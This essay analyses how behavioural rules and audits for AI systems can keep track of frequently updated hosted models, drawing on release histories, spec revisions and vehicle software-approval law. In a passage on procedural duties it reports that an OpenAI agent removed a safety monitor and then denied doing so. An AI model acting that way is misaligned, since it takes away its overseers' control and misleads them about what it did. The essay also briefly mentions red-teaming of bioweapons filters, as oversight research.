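# Regulating AI behaviour when the model changes every few months

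## What changes when an AI model is updated

Governments, customers and developers set rules for how artificial intelligence (AI) systems may behave. A statute may forbid a hiring tool to discriminate between applicants, and a hospital's contract may forbid an assistant ever to recommend a drug dose. Developers also publish their own policies. A behavioural rule is a requirement on what an AI system may or must do in use. Somebody has to test a system to find out whether it meets the rule. The test produces a finding, which is a result about the system's behaviour or abilities on a given date.

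A rule can stay unchanged for a decade, but a finding of compliance applies only to the version tested. A version is one exact combination of model weights, instructions, filters, tools and serving settings, and the company may change that combination the following week. The rule still binds the updated system, but the evidence of compliance concerns a version that people may no longer be using. The updated system may still comply, but nobody has checked. A regulator who treats the old pass as current is assuming that the update changed too little to affect the result.

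*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) divides a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that a particular configuration was evaluated and found to have some property, and the second is that people who later use the system under the same name are reaching that configuration. The evaluation can be sound even if later users are reaching something else. This problem is rare with ordinary software, because a security notice lists the affected versions and a published version doesn't change. With a hosted AI model, the customer sends a request to a name, and the provider (the company that builds and serves the model) assembles the service behind that name when the request arrives.

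A model can change between its evaluation and its launch. In November 2026, early testers of OpenAI's models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol complained that they got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had probably missed them, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). If Sottiaux is right, those reviewers tested a version that the public never got. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot easily check his claim.

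### The layers that can change

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. A provider changes them with a new training run or with fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on selected examples. Some providers also let a deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or decisions, fine-tune a private copy, though OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Deployers and outside auditors normally cannot inspect the weights of a hosted model, so they rely on the provider to tell them whether the weights have changed. A deployer that downloads an openly published model and runs it on its own machines can check the file itself.

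System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's message, setting its role, tone and limits. The provider writes them for its own apps. A deployer that reaches the model through the API, the interface other software uses to send requests, writes its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reference page links to the instructions the model uses in Anthropic's apps, but an auditor sees a deployer's instructions only if the deployer hands them over. Anyone who tests Fable 5 through the API is testing it without the app's instructions.

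Safety filters, often separate classifiers, inspect requests or answers and block some of them. The provider sets these filters, and a deployer can add more. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with stricter cybersecurity safeguards that it says may constrain some legitimate vulnerability research, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Users who are refused can't see the threshold that triggered the refusal. Deployers can also send requests that Fable 5's classifiers refuse to another Claude model, so that one product answers with two models. A finding that "the system refuses" may therefore describe a filter and have little bearing on what the model itself would have produced.

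Tools let a model act, for instance by searching the web or sending an email, and memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Both can change without a new model. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 7 July 2026 describe an extension of Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, which until then could only search and read. With an administrator's consent, Claude could now send email, manage calendars and create files. Three days later Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with individual entries that the model reads and updates during a conversation. For a rule such as "must not contact customers without approval", the connector change probably matters more than most retraining would, but administrators can see and control it. Memory is harder to audit because its contents differ between users, and a tester's new account will not behave quite like one with a year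 of history. In August Anthropic had memory on by default for individual plans and off by default for organisations, so on the same day one customer could be using Claude with memory and another without it.

When a request leaves a setting unspecified, the provider's default applies. Providers document these defaults, so an attentive deployer can follow the changes, but one who never chose a value may not know the setting exists. GPT-5 reasoned at medium effort by default. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the default changed to none with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and was back at medium with GPT-5.5 the following April. Providers also remove settings. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the same setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Testers often fix temperature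 at zero to make results easier to repeat, and they would have to change that protocol for these models.

Serving infrastructure is the hardware and software needed to run the model at scale, including the router that directs each request. Only the provider changes it, and outsiders mostly learn of a change from the provider, if at all. OpenAI's updates in 2026 suggest that knowing which layer changed is not enough to know how much the change matters. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged, which would probably not lead anyone to repeat an audit. In March, it fixed GPT-5.4's image encoder and said no action was required. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models understood pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

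Ristea and Mavroudis tried to measure how often the configuration behind a model name varies. OpenAI's older interface returned a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that the company describes as identifying the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, from one account and with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers, even though four of the six names carried dates and were supposed to be fixed. This is good evidence that configurations rotate constantly, but much weaker evidence about behaviour, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers and a new code need not mean a different answer. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer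 interface, so researchers are losing this way of detecting changes.

Even when providers announce a change, the people who rely on the system may still not take it in. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for cases where expert users cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. Sometimes there is no usable record of the change, and sometimes the record is in another department or is too technical for a clinician to realistically read during acute care. They recommend neither disclosing every change, because the important notices would be buried, nor freezing the system, because it would gradually stop fitting the conditions around it. So somebody has to decide which changes to report, and to whom.

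### Snapshots, aliases and successors

A snapshot is a model that the provider offers under a fixed name, traditionally one containing a date, and promises not to replace. An alias is a general name that the provider redirects to newer models over time. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI redirected the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Customers whose software used the alias got a different voice model that day without changing anything, though they could still request the previous model by its October-dated name.

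The date in a model's name used to be a decent guide to whether the name referred to a fixed snapshot or to an alias that could move to a newer one. In October 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* told customers that aliases would move to a new snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and recommended dated names for finished products. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, so a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot, a confusion that Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also gives an undated name as the default snapshot. Anthropic's versioning page says that a snapshot's weights stay fixed, but the router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour.

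OpenAI openly changes the model behind the name "chat-latest", and logged new snapshots on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Between June and August, the description of chat-latest also changed from the "Instant" model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to paying subscribers. If an auditor records the name without a date, readers cannot tell which snapshot was tested.

A provider can change a model under the same name or replace it. In the first case, the name stays the same but requests to it start to return different results. This can happen when an alias is redirected or, with a snapshot, when a filter or server changes. In a replacement, the provider retires one name and recommends a different model. Replacements usually change far more, but the provider announces the date in advance. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models,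 three months for specialised variants and image models, and possibly only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. The dated GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots nonetheless got three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Anthropic promises 60 days for publicly released models. During the notice period, a deployer can run both models on the same cases and compare the results. After the old model is retired, ordinary requests to it fail, and an outside researcher generally cannot repeat the original test.

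When a provider changes a model without changing its name, the deployer has no period in which both versions are available unless the provider keeps the earlier snapshot. The change may be trivial or large. In April 2025, an unannounced update made GPT-4o markedly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days.

A model's recommended replacement may not resemble it. OpenAI directs users of GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model two generations later. The recommendation can also change. Anthropic shut down Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026 and now directs its former users to Sonnet 5.5, which did not exist at the time.

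### The pace of releases in 2026

OpenAI or Anthropic released a new general-purpose model in nine of the ten months from February to November 2026, not counting specialised variants, previews and Anthropic's Mythos line.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) |
| March | GPT-5.4 (5th), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17th) | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 (24th) | Opus 4.7 (16th) |
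| May | – | Opus 4.8 (28th) |
| June | – | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9th) | Opus 5 (24th) |
| August | – | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | Fable 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd*), Sonnet 5.5 (28th*) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) | Haiku 5.5 (7th*) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Fable 5.2 (9th*) |

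The starred dates are inferences. Anthropic guarantees each of these models until a stated day in 2027, and for every 2026 model in its release notes that day is exactly one year after launch. The November date for OpenAI matches the publication date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). This safety document covers both models and already has a change log.

Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that. An auditor who began a three-month study of Fable 5 on launch day would have reported after Fable 5.1 was on sale. The auditor would also have lost access from 12 June until 1 July, while Anthropic had Fable 5 suspended.

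Careful deployers don't have to move as fast as the release calendar suggests. A company that builds on the Fable 5 snapshot can expect to keep it until at least June 2027, and its findings about the weights stay relevant for as long as it keeps that snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, was available for fourteen months, and users had notice of its retirement only in the last two. Users of an alias have less control, as do people who use the providers' own apps, where the provider decides when tools and memory change.

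### Older fields with the same problem

Regulators of other products had to deal with changing software and models before general-purpose AI arrived. When US regulators authorise a medical device, they can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the maker may later make without a new application. The comparison is useful because the maker and the regulator must agree in advance on which changes to a learned model are acceptable and how to test them.

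Vehicle authorities grant type approval to a design that meets the rules, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Carmakers now send new software to cars already on the road, so the authorities have had to work out how to tell whether an updated car still matches the design they approved.

In model risk management, banks list the quantitative models they rely on, validate them through independent checks, monitor them and limit their use. Some of these models come from outside vendors that do not disclose how they work, which puts the bank in roughly the same position as a company that builds its product on someone else's AI model.

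## Choosing what a behavioural rule applies to

Suppose a company runs a homework app for teenagers on a hosted model, and a legislature wants to ensure the app never encourages self-harm. The legislature could write a rule about the model, the app, the developer's practices, or the injury to a teenager. This choice determines which company has to act and what happens to the rule when the provider releases a new version of the model.

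### Four things a rule can bind

A rule about a named model puts the duty on its provider. Thousands of products may run on the same weights and share the same weakness, so one test of the model can replace many product tests. The provider is also the only one who can retrain a hosted model. For dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody design a pathogen, a rule about the model is probably the best choice. But a rule about Claude Fable 5 lapses in practice once users move to Fable 5.1. A legislature can avoid that by covering a class, such as every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so that the duty passes to the successor. A model-level rule also misses much of what a user interacts with. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec, the company's public standard for model behaviour, describes the model and leaves out other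 parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring.

The legislature could instead apply the rule to the app in its stated use, whatever model it runs on. Most harm depends on the use. One company may use a model to write advertising copy while another uses the same model to reject job applicants, and it makes little sense to hold both to a hiring rule. A product rule also still applies if the deployer changes model supplier. However, it makes the deployer responsible for a component it can't inspect, and the deployer may unknowingly break the rule after the provider adjusts a safety filter. This kind of rule is also hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, which have no single stated use. Even with the homework app, some students will confide in it about their mental health, though its makers don't intend it for that.

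Lawmakers can also regulate how the developer works, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) largely do. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A procedural duty like this covers models that nobody has trained yet, and it suits a regulator who knows less than the company about what to test.

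However, a developer can follow every procedure and still release a model that behaves badly. OpenAI says its models depart from the Spec partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation, and both problems can arise even when no one skips a step. In late October 2026 the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Meeting a procedural goal can be a real achievement and still give a regulator little information about the next model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to find as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, and met the goal in October, ahead of schedule. This is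 good evidence about Anthropic's testing method, but not about how a later Claude model will treat a distressed teenager.

Liability law applies to the result of the app's behaviour. If the app contributes to a student's injury, the family can sue, and the court doesn't need a rule written for that version, or for AI at all. Similarly, under consumer-protection law, a company that advertises its app as safe for teenagers has to keep the claim true after every update. The best argument for this approach is that it leaves prevention to the company, which knows its product best, and covers kinds of harm that no legislature foresaw. But a lawsuit usually follows the injury, and compensation can't undo a suicide. By the time experts testify, the provider may have retired the model, so nobody can rerun the conversation. The provider and the deployer will also each have reasons to blame the other's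 part of the system. A consumer regulator can act on a false claim before anyone gets hurt, but only once it finds out that an update made the claim false.

For conduct such as encouraging self-harm, the main rule should probably apply to the app in use, because that is where people can observe the conduct. The app's operator can't meet this duty alone, so the model provider needs procedural duties to announce changes and give access to new versions. Liability law still applies to whatever testing misses.

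### When the developer rewrites its own standard

An auditor without a detailed statute may use the developer's published policy as the standard. The developer can hardly call its own policy unfair, but it can revise the policy whenever it likes.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added defaults on human agency and social norms and retired most of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra three days before the update, which changed the published account of how that model should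 behave, whether or not the model itself changed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions of the Spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the red lines unchanged. One edit could still change an audit result. OpenAI ranks the rules in the Spec by who may override them. Neither users nor deployers can override a root-level rule, but a user can switch off a user-level rule by asking explicitly. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as files an agent deletes along the way, from root to user level. If an agent causes side effects after its user has told it not to worry about them, an auditor might record the same transcript as a violation under the old edition and a pass under the new one. The practical difference may be small. Mowshowitz relays an assessment by Claude Opus that nothing functional changed,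 given what users could already do.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec for a point zero to three months ahead, and has never presented it as a description of what its models do today. In October it repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text, as Constantin reported. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right because the rule was bad, but it also means that an auditor can see a failure disappear without any change to the model. Changes to the Spec also affect comparisons over time. OpenAI measured rising compliance across its successive models, and acknowledged that a small part of the rise came from judging older models by newer policies.

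Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution, is hard to audit against even when nobody edits it. Nolan (2026) reported in January that the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards explaining its reasons to the model. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution*, and concede that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same answer showed good judgement, though the constitution's few absolute prohibitions are easier to test.

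Askell and colleagues also expect the document to change in important ways. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wants Anthropic to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus about every amendment, and to say so publicly if it overrules either. He also thinks Anthropic can't quietly drop the old text, because so much discussion of it will end up in the training data of later models. If he's right, a new Claude model may learn from a standard Anthropic has already replaced.

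An auditor checking whether a company delivered what it described can reasonably use the edition in force when the model was released, bearing in mind that OpenAI writes slightly ahead of its models. This doesn't work for comparing GPT-6.1 Terra with GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI changed the text between the two releases. For that, the auditor needs one fixed text and can copy the relevant passages, with their date, into the audit plan. Nobody needs permission to do this, because OpenAI (2025) dedicated the October 2025 edition of the Spec to the public domain, and Anthropic did the same with its constitution.

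Customers should also specify a fixed version of the policy in their contracts. A clause requiring the model to follow "the provider's current policy" lets the provider change the contract's terms by editing a web page. If the developer later adopts a stricter standard, the auditor can report a second score against it. A statutory duty shouldn't change when a developer edits its policy.

### Models that never leave the company

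Developers run some models only internally, to write code, carry out experiments and help build the next model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, for research. Internal models may also get access that no customer would, such as permission to start training runs. Developers' published standards mostly concern other models. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for general-access Claude models and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI wrote the 2025 Spec for the models that power its products.

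A rule that takes effect on release may never apply to a model used only inside the company that built it. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a frontier model available to a third party. Both laws address internal use separately. Large developers must review their risk assessments when they decide to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and must send regulators confidential quarterly summaries. But neither law defines "extensively", so it could refer to hours of use, the number of staff, or how much the company relies on the results.

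The EU's AI Act may go further. Kwon and Casper read it as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, though they call the boundaries untested. Even on that reading, the regulator mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The company has to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market.

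Internal models can also change more gradually than public ones. Customers want a stable product, which gives a provider some reason to update a public model in distinct versions, but staff can fine-tune an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and copy it for different teams. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and alters daily through February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose.

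One way to deal with this is to attach the rule to permissions. Before a model may change production code or start a training run, somebody would have to test it with that permission switched on. The company would then have the duties of a deployer towards its own model, and the rule wouldn't depend on a release date. Outsiders would still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October 2026 with examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Publishing them was useful, but a regulator can't tell from a company's examples how many other cases there were.

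### A self-harm rule that survives an update

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec includes a root-level rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The rule also applies when the signs of risk are indirect. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. An answer that only names shops breaks the rule. OpenAI wants the assistant to express concern and point the user to crisis help.

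The example makes the intended conduct fairly clear. A regulator who copied the sentence into law would still have to decide how often the homework app may fail, under what conditions, and who must prove that it complies. A fuller version, with illustrative numbers, might look like this.

| Element | Rule for the homework app |
|---|---|
| Conduct | The app must not encourage self-harm, describe methods or help a user obtain the means. If a user shows signs of risk, it must respond with concern and offer local crisis help. |
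| Conditions | Direct and indirect statements, in every language the app supports, in short and long conversations, with memory on and off, and with the app's own instructions, tools and filters running. |
| Measure | Clinicians grade the app's answers in 3,000 different risk conversations and 500 harmless ones that use similar words. |
| Threshold | No encouragement, methods or means in any of the 3,000. Crisis help missing in at most 1% of them. Unneeded crisis messages in at most 5% of the 500. |
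| Versions covered | Every version that users can reach, under any model name, including fallback models. |
| Who must show compliance | The app's operator, before users receive a changed version. The model's provider must give notice and early access. |

The conditions include long conversations because OpenAI acknowledged in the same edition that a ChatGPT conversation can grow longer than the model can process, and that the system then cuts part of it. If a student mentions suicide early in the evening and asks about rope three hours later, the system may have cut the first message before the model answers the second. A test of single questions would miss that failure.

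An app that passes the test may still sometimes fail. If the true rate of serious failure is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The operator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below roughly one in a thousand, provided the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. If students have 20,000 such conversations with the app in a year, the result is compatible with up to about 20 serious failures. A regulator who finds that unacceptable needs a bigger test. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean conversations, and clinicians could hardly grade that many for every update. The operator would probably use an AI model to grade them, and would then have to keep that model fixed as well.

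The harmless conversations matter because an app could pass the rest of the test by answering every mention of rope with a helpline number. A student planning a climbing trip should get an answer about climbing. Askell and colleagues similarly suspect that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. The proposed rule partly avoids this by requiring crisis help only where there are signs of risk. It still pushes developers towards caution, and the 5% limit is a guess at how much caution users should have to tolerate.

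Because the rule isn't tied to a particular model, it still applies when the provider replaces one model with another. The operator has to produce a new test result, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the new version is worse. Repeating every test is a heavy burden for a small company, which could reasonably rely on the provider's tests for some conditions, such as the range of languages, and test the finished app on a smaller sample with its own instructions and tools. If the provider changes a filter without notice, the regulator should be able to pursue the provider, since the operator couldn't have known it needed to test again.

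## Recording which version a finding describes

If the homework app passes its self-harm test in January, its operator may have to show in June which version passed. The provider may have changed a filter in March without changing the model's name. Vehicle authorities have dealt with part of this problem by giving the approved software its own identifier.

### How a car's approval keeps up with its software

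Suppose a carmaker wants to send new power-steering software to cars that people already own. Drivers have complained that the wheel feels too light in town, so the new software reduces the motor's assistance at low speed. An authority approved the steering under UN Regulation No. 79, but a laboratory had tested it with the old software. The UN (2021) set out a procedure for such updates in Regulation No. 156.

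The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. An approval authority examines these processes. In Britain this includes interviews, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the VCA, the national approval authority. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority may check the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate. Approvals already granted stay valid if the certificate expires. The authority also tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the maker has put its documented measures in place. It doesn't inspect every later update, so it relies heavily on the maker to judge which ones matter.

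The steering software has an RX software identification number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so the steering software has an R79SWIN and the braking software has a different number. Each RXSWIN covers all the software that contributes to what the authority approved under that regulation. For each RXSWIN, the maker keeps a register of the exact software versions, with checksums or similar data that would reveal an altered file. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the maker doesn't store the number on the car, it has to declare the software versions to the authority and make those readable through the port instead.

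Before releasing the update, the maker must determine whether it affects the approval. The maker checks whether the new software changes any parameter that the authority used to approve the steering, whether it adds, alters or switches on a function that the car lacked at the time, and whether the old test results still cover the modified car. For example, if the update reduces steering assistance, the driver needs more effort to turn the wheel, so the laboratory's earlier measurements of that effort no longer apply. The maker must also check connected systems. If the lane-keeping function uses the same steering motor, the update may affect a second approval.

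The maker therefore asks the authority to extend the steering approval. Regulation 156 sets out the procedure that UN vehicle regulations generally use for modifications. The authority can accept that the modified vehicle still complies, or require a new report from the technical service, which carries out approval tests. If satisfied, it issues an extension with its own serial number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation. The maker then gives the steering software a new R79SWIN.

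If the update had only corrected the wording of a diagnostic message, the maker would have entered the new software version in its register and kept the old R79SWIN. An unchanged RXSWIN therefore means that the maker judged any changes to be irrelevant to the approval, even though the code may have changed. An authority that doubts this judgement can examine the records. For every update, the maker has to record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have approvals, whether the maker sought a new approval, and confirmation that the update passed its checks. The maker must also list the target cars and confirm that the update fits the last known hardware and software of each.

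If the maker sends the update wirelessly, it must also be able to tell the driver beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. The car must have enough power to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. The maker must ensure that the car can't move during the installation, because driving while the steering software is being replaced would be unsafe. If the update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Afterwards the driver must be able to find out whether the update worked.

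### The RXSWIN debate in 2026

Under the original text, makers could choose whether to use RXSWINs. In November 2025 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the 01 series of amendments, which revised the RXSWIN provisions. The amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 for every party that applies Regulation 156, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). *UN R156*, from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a working paper on how to read the amendments. Under that reading, a maker that updates registered vehicles must assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses for that update, unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned.

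At the same meeting the forum adopted model wording for its other regulations. The clause, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), requires the maker to supply enough detail, such as software versions and system parameters, to identify all the hardware and software that influences the performance under test. This information becomes an appendix to the test report. AI auditors could copy the clause almost word for word, because it ties the finding to the configuration on the day of the test, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

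The UN still has to put the wording into each regulation, and carmakers and governments disagreed in 2026 about how to do it. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, had listed this step as an open point. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan covering 13 regulations, including the one on steering. The plan would also let carmakers seek separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, which may have different hardware. In September the responsible UN working party postponed the amended text until its next session.

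OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted in February that a clause in every regulation would add much. It warned that the regulations could refer to each other in a circle, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records. France replied that the forum had set no deadline but wanted the work done promptly. In a related dispute about repeated paperwork, the working paper on the 01 series proposes dropping the duty to declare software versions again after each update, because makers would already declare them under each regulation.

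In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the maker's register. This seems to be the most important of these questions for AI. A register that only one authority can open does little to help a hospital in another country find out whether a finding applies to the system it uses.

Germany reported that assessment and enforcement were harder in a case where one authority had certified a maker's update processes and another had approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both. The UK objected that the certificate covers a maker's whole organisation, and that large makers deal with several authorities, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). AI regulators could face the same difficulty if one reviews a developer's procedures and another tests its products.

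### What an identifier for an AI model can prove

An outsider using a hosted AI model sees only its name, its answers and whatever other information the provider sends. Ristea and Mavroudis define precisely when a name is stable enough to identify the system that a finding describes. They write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration a person reaches by requesting the name *i* in the context *c*, which includes the date, the region and the type of account. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*.

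By this definition, a name can be stable for one customer over a week but unstable across countries on a single day. A provider that tests a new filter on a tenth of its users makes the name unstable, even though most people notice nothing. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of xAI's model Grok. In late December 2025, people reported that it could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. It remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

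A dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, identifies the snapshot the tester requested, but not the filters and servers that were running. A version number without a date may not even identify the model that answered. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and from 8 October sent requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. A company that tested Gemini 3.7 in September and didn't change its code was using Gemini 3.8 by mid-October. Google announced the redirection in its changelog, but the company could have learned of it there only if someone was reading it.

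A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, is a much stricter identifier. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different code. An auditor who records the hash of an openly published model can later prove that another copy has exactly the same weights. The hash doesn't cover the instructions, filters or settings around the weights unless the auditor hashes those as well. It also doesn't show how much a change matters, since a trivial edit and a complete retraining both produce a new code.

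The provider of a hosted model could also publish a hash and run a different file. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest cryptographic attestation inside the provider's infrastructure as one remedy. In a typical design, secure hardware measures the software loaded on a server and signs the measurement, and the customer compares it with the published hash. This would be much stronger evidence of which version is running than a name, but the provider has to cooperate, and the signature covers only the layers that somebody chose to measure.

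Facchini proposes that every response should include the version of the model that produced it. This served-version string would immediately reveal when a model name had been redirected to a different version, provided the string identifies the model that actually ran and doesn't just repeat the customer's request. It still wouldn't reflect many changes to filters or infrastructure. Claude Fable 5.1 gave measurably different results in Facchini's tests five weeks apart while its string stayed the same, although a single repetition can't rule out ordinary variation. OpenAI's system fingerprint, by contrast, changed too often for an auditor to tell which changes mattered.

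The customer also has to save the string. Facchini's software didn't save it in September 2025, and a year later OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far. Only the old collection code now shows which OpenAI model the first audit requested.

Logs of filters and settings can supply some of the information that is still missing. The homework app's operator can record its own instructions, tools, memory settings and reasoning effort, including any value it left at the default. Only the provider can record which filters ran and where it routed the request. If the provider supplied those entries, an auditor could tell whether the model had refused a dangerous question or a filter had blocked it. These logs needn't contain students' conversations, because version numbers and settings are enough to identify the configuration. But the companies write these logs themselves, so an auditor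 has to trust them or find a way to check them.

Testers should keep the same kind of record for their own equipment. Facchini saved the prompts for the 2025 and 2026 audits, and the two files are identical byte for byte, so a change in wording can't explain the different results. For the homework app, the operator would also need to save the grading instructions and the name of any AI model that graded the answers.

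A provider could issue identifiers like the RXSWIN, one for each behavioural rule, but they would mostly help with changes to filters, instructions and tools. The identifier for the self-harm rule might cover the weights, the app's instructions, the crisis filter and the way the system shortens long conversations. Adding a calendar tool wouldn't change it if the operator had good reason to think the tool irrelevant, so auditors wouldn't have to react to every minor update. Vehicle engineers can usually say which control units affect the steering, but a model's weights affect all of its behaviour at once, so any retraining would have to change every rule's identifier. Even for filters, instructions and tools, the scheme would need an exact register behind it, as in a car.

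### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider can also look for a change in the answers themselves. One different answer proves little, because a model's wording is usually partly random, so a tester needs many answers to the same prompts, some saved at the time of the audit and some collected later. Model equality testing checks whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer had the same probability both times.

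The tester first chooses a measure of similarity between two answers, such as how many short sequences of letters they share. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. The tester calculates how far the old and new answers depart from this pattern, then mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation. A few thousand random splits show how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the random ones, a change is the more likely explanation.

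The number of answers needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose a model refused a borderline request 30% of the time in January and now refuses it 50% of the time. About 90 answers from each date give an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. If the refusal rate has only moved to 35%, the tester needs nearly 1,400 answers from each date for the same chance. Comparing whole answers across many prompts can take fewer answers than counting refusals, but small changes still take many to detect. Facchini's audit used 5,400 requests per model. By its own calculation, this gave an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in the gap between two groups of applicants.

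Tracking log-probabilities takes far fewer requests than counting answers, where the provider allows it. Before choosing each word or part of a word, a model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities, so the tester can read them directly instead of estimating them. Suppose the probability that an answer begins with "No" rises from 30% to 31%. Detecting that change by counting would take about 33,000 answers from each date. The logarithm moves from −1.204 to −1.171. If repeated requests normally vary by about 0.02, fewer than ten readings from each date should be enough.

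This sensitivity can also be a problem, because moving a model to different hardware may shift the probabilities slightly without changing any answer that a user would notice. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement several times on the day of the audit to see how much it varies when nothing has supposedly changed. In Facchini's study, the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol moved about as much within a single run as it did over the next five weeks, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have raised a false alarm.

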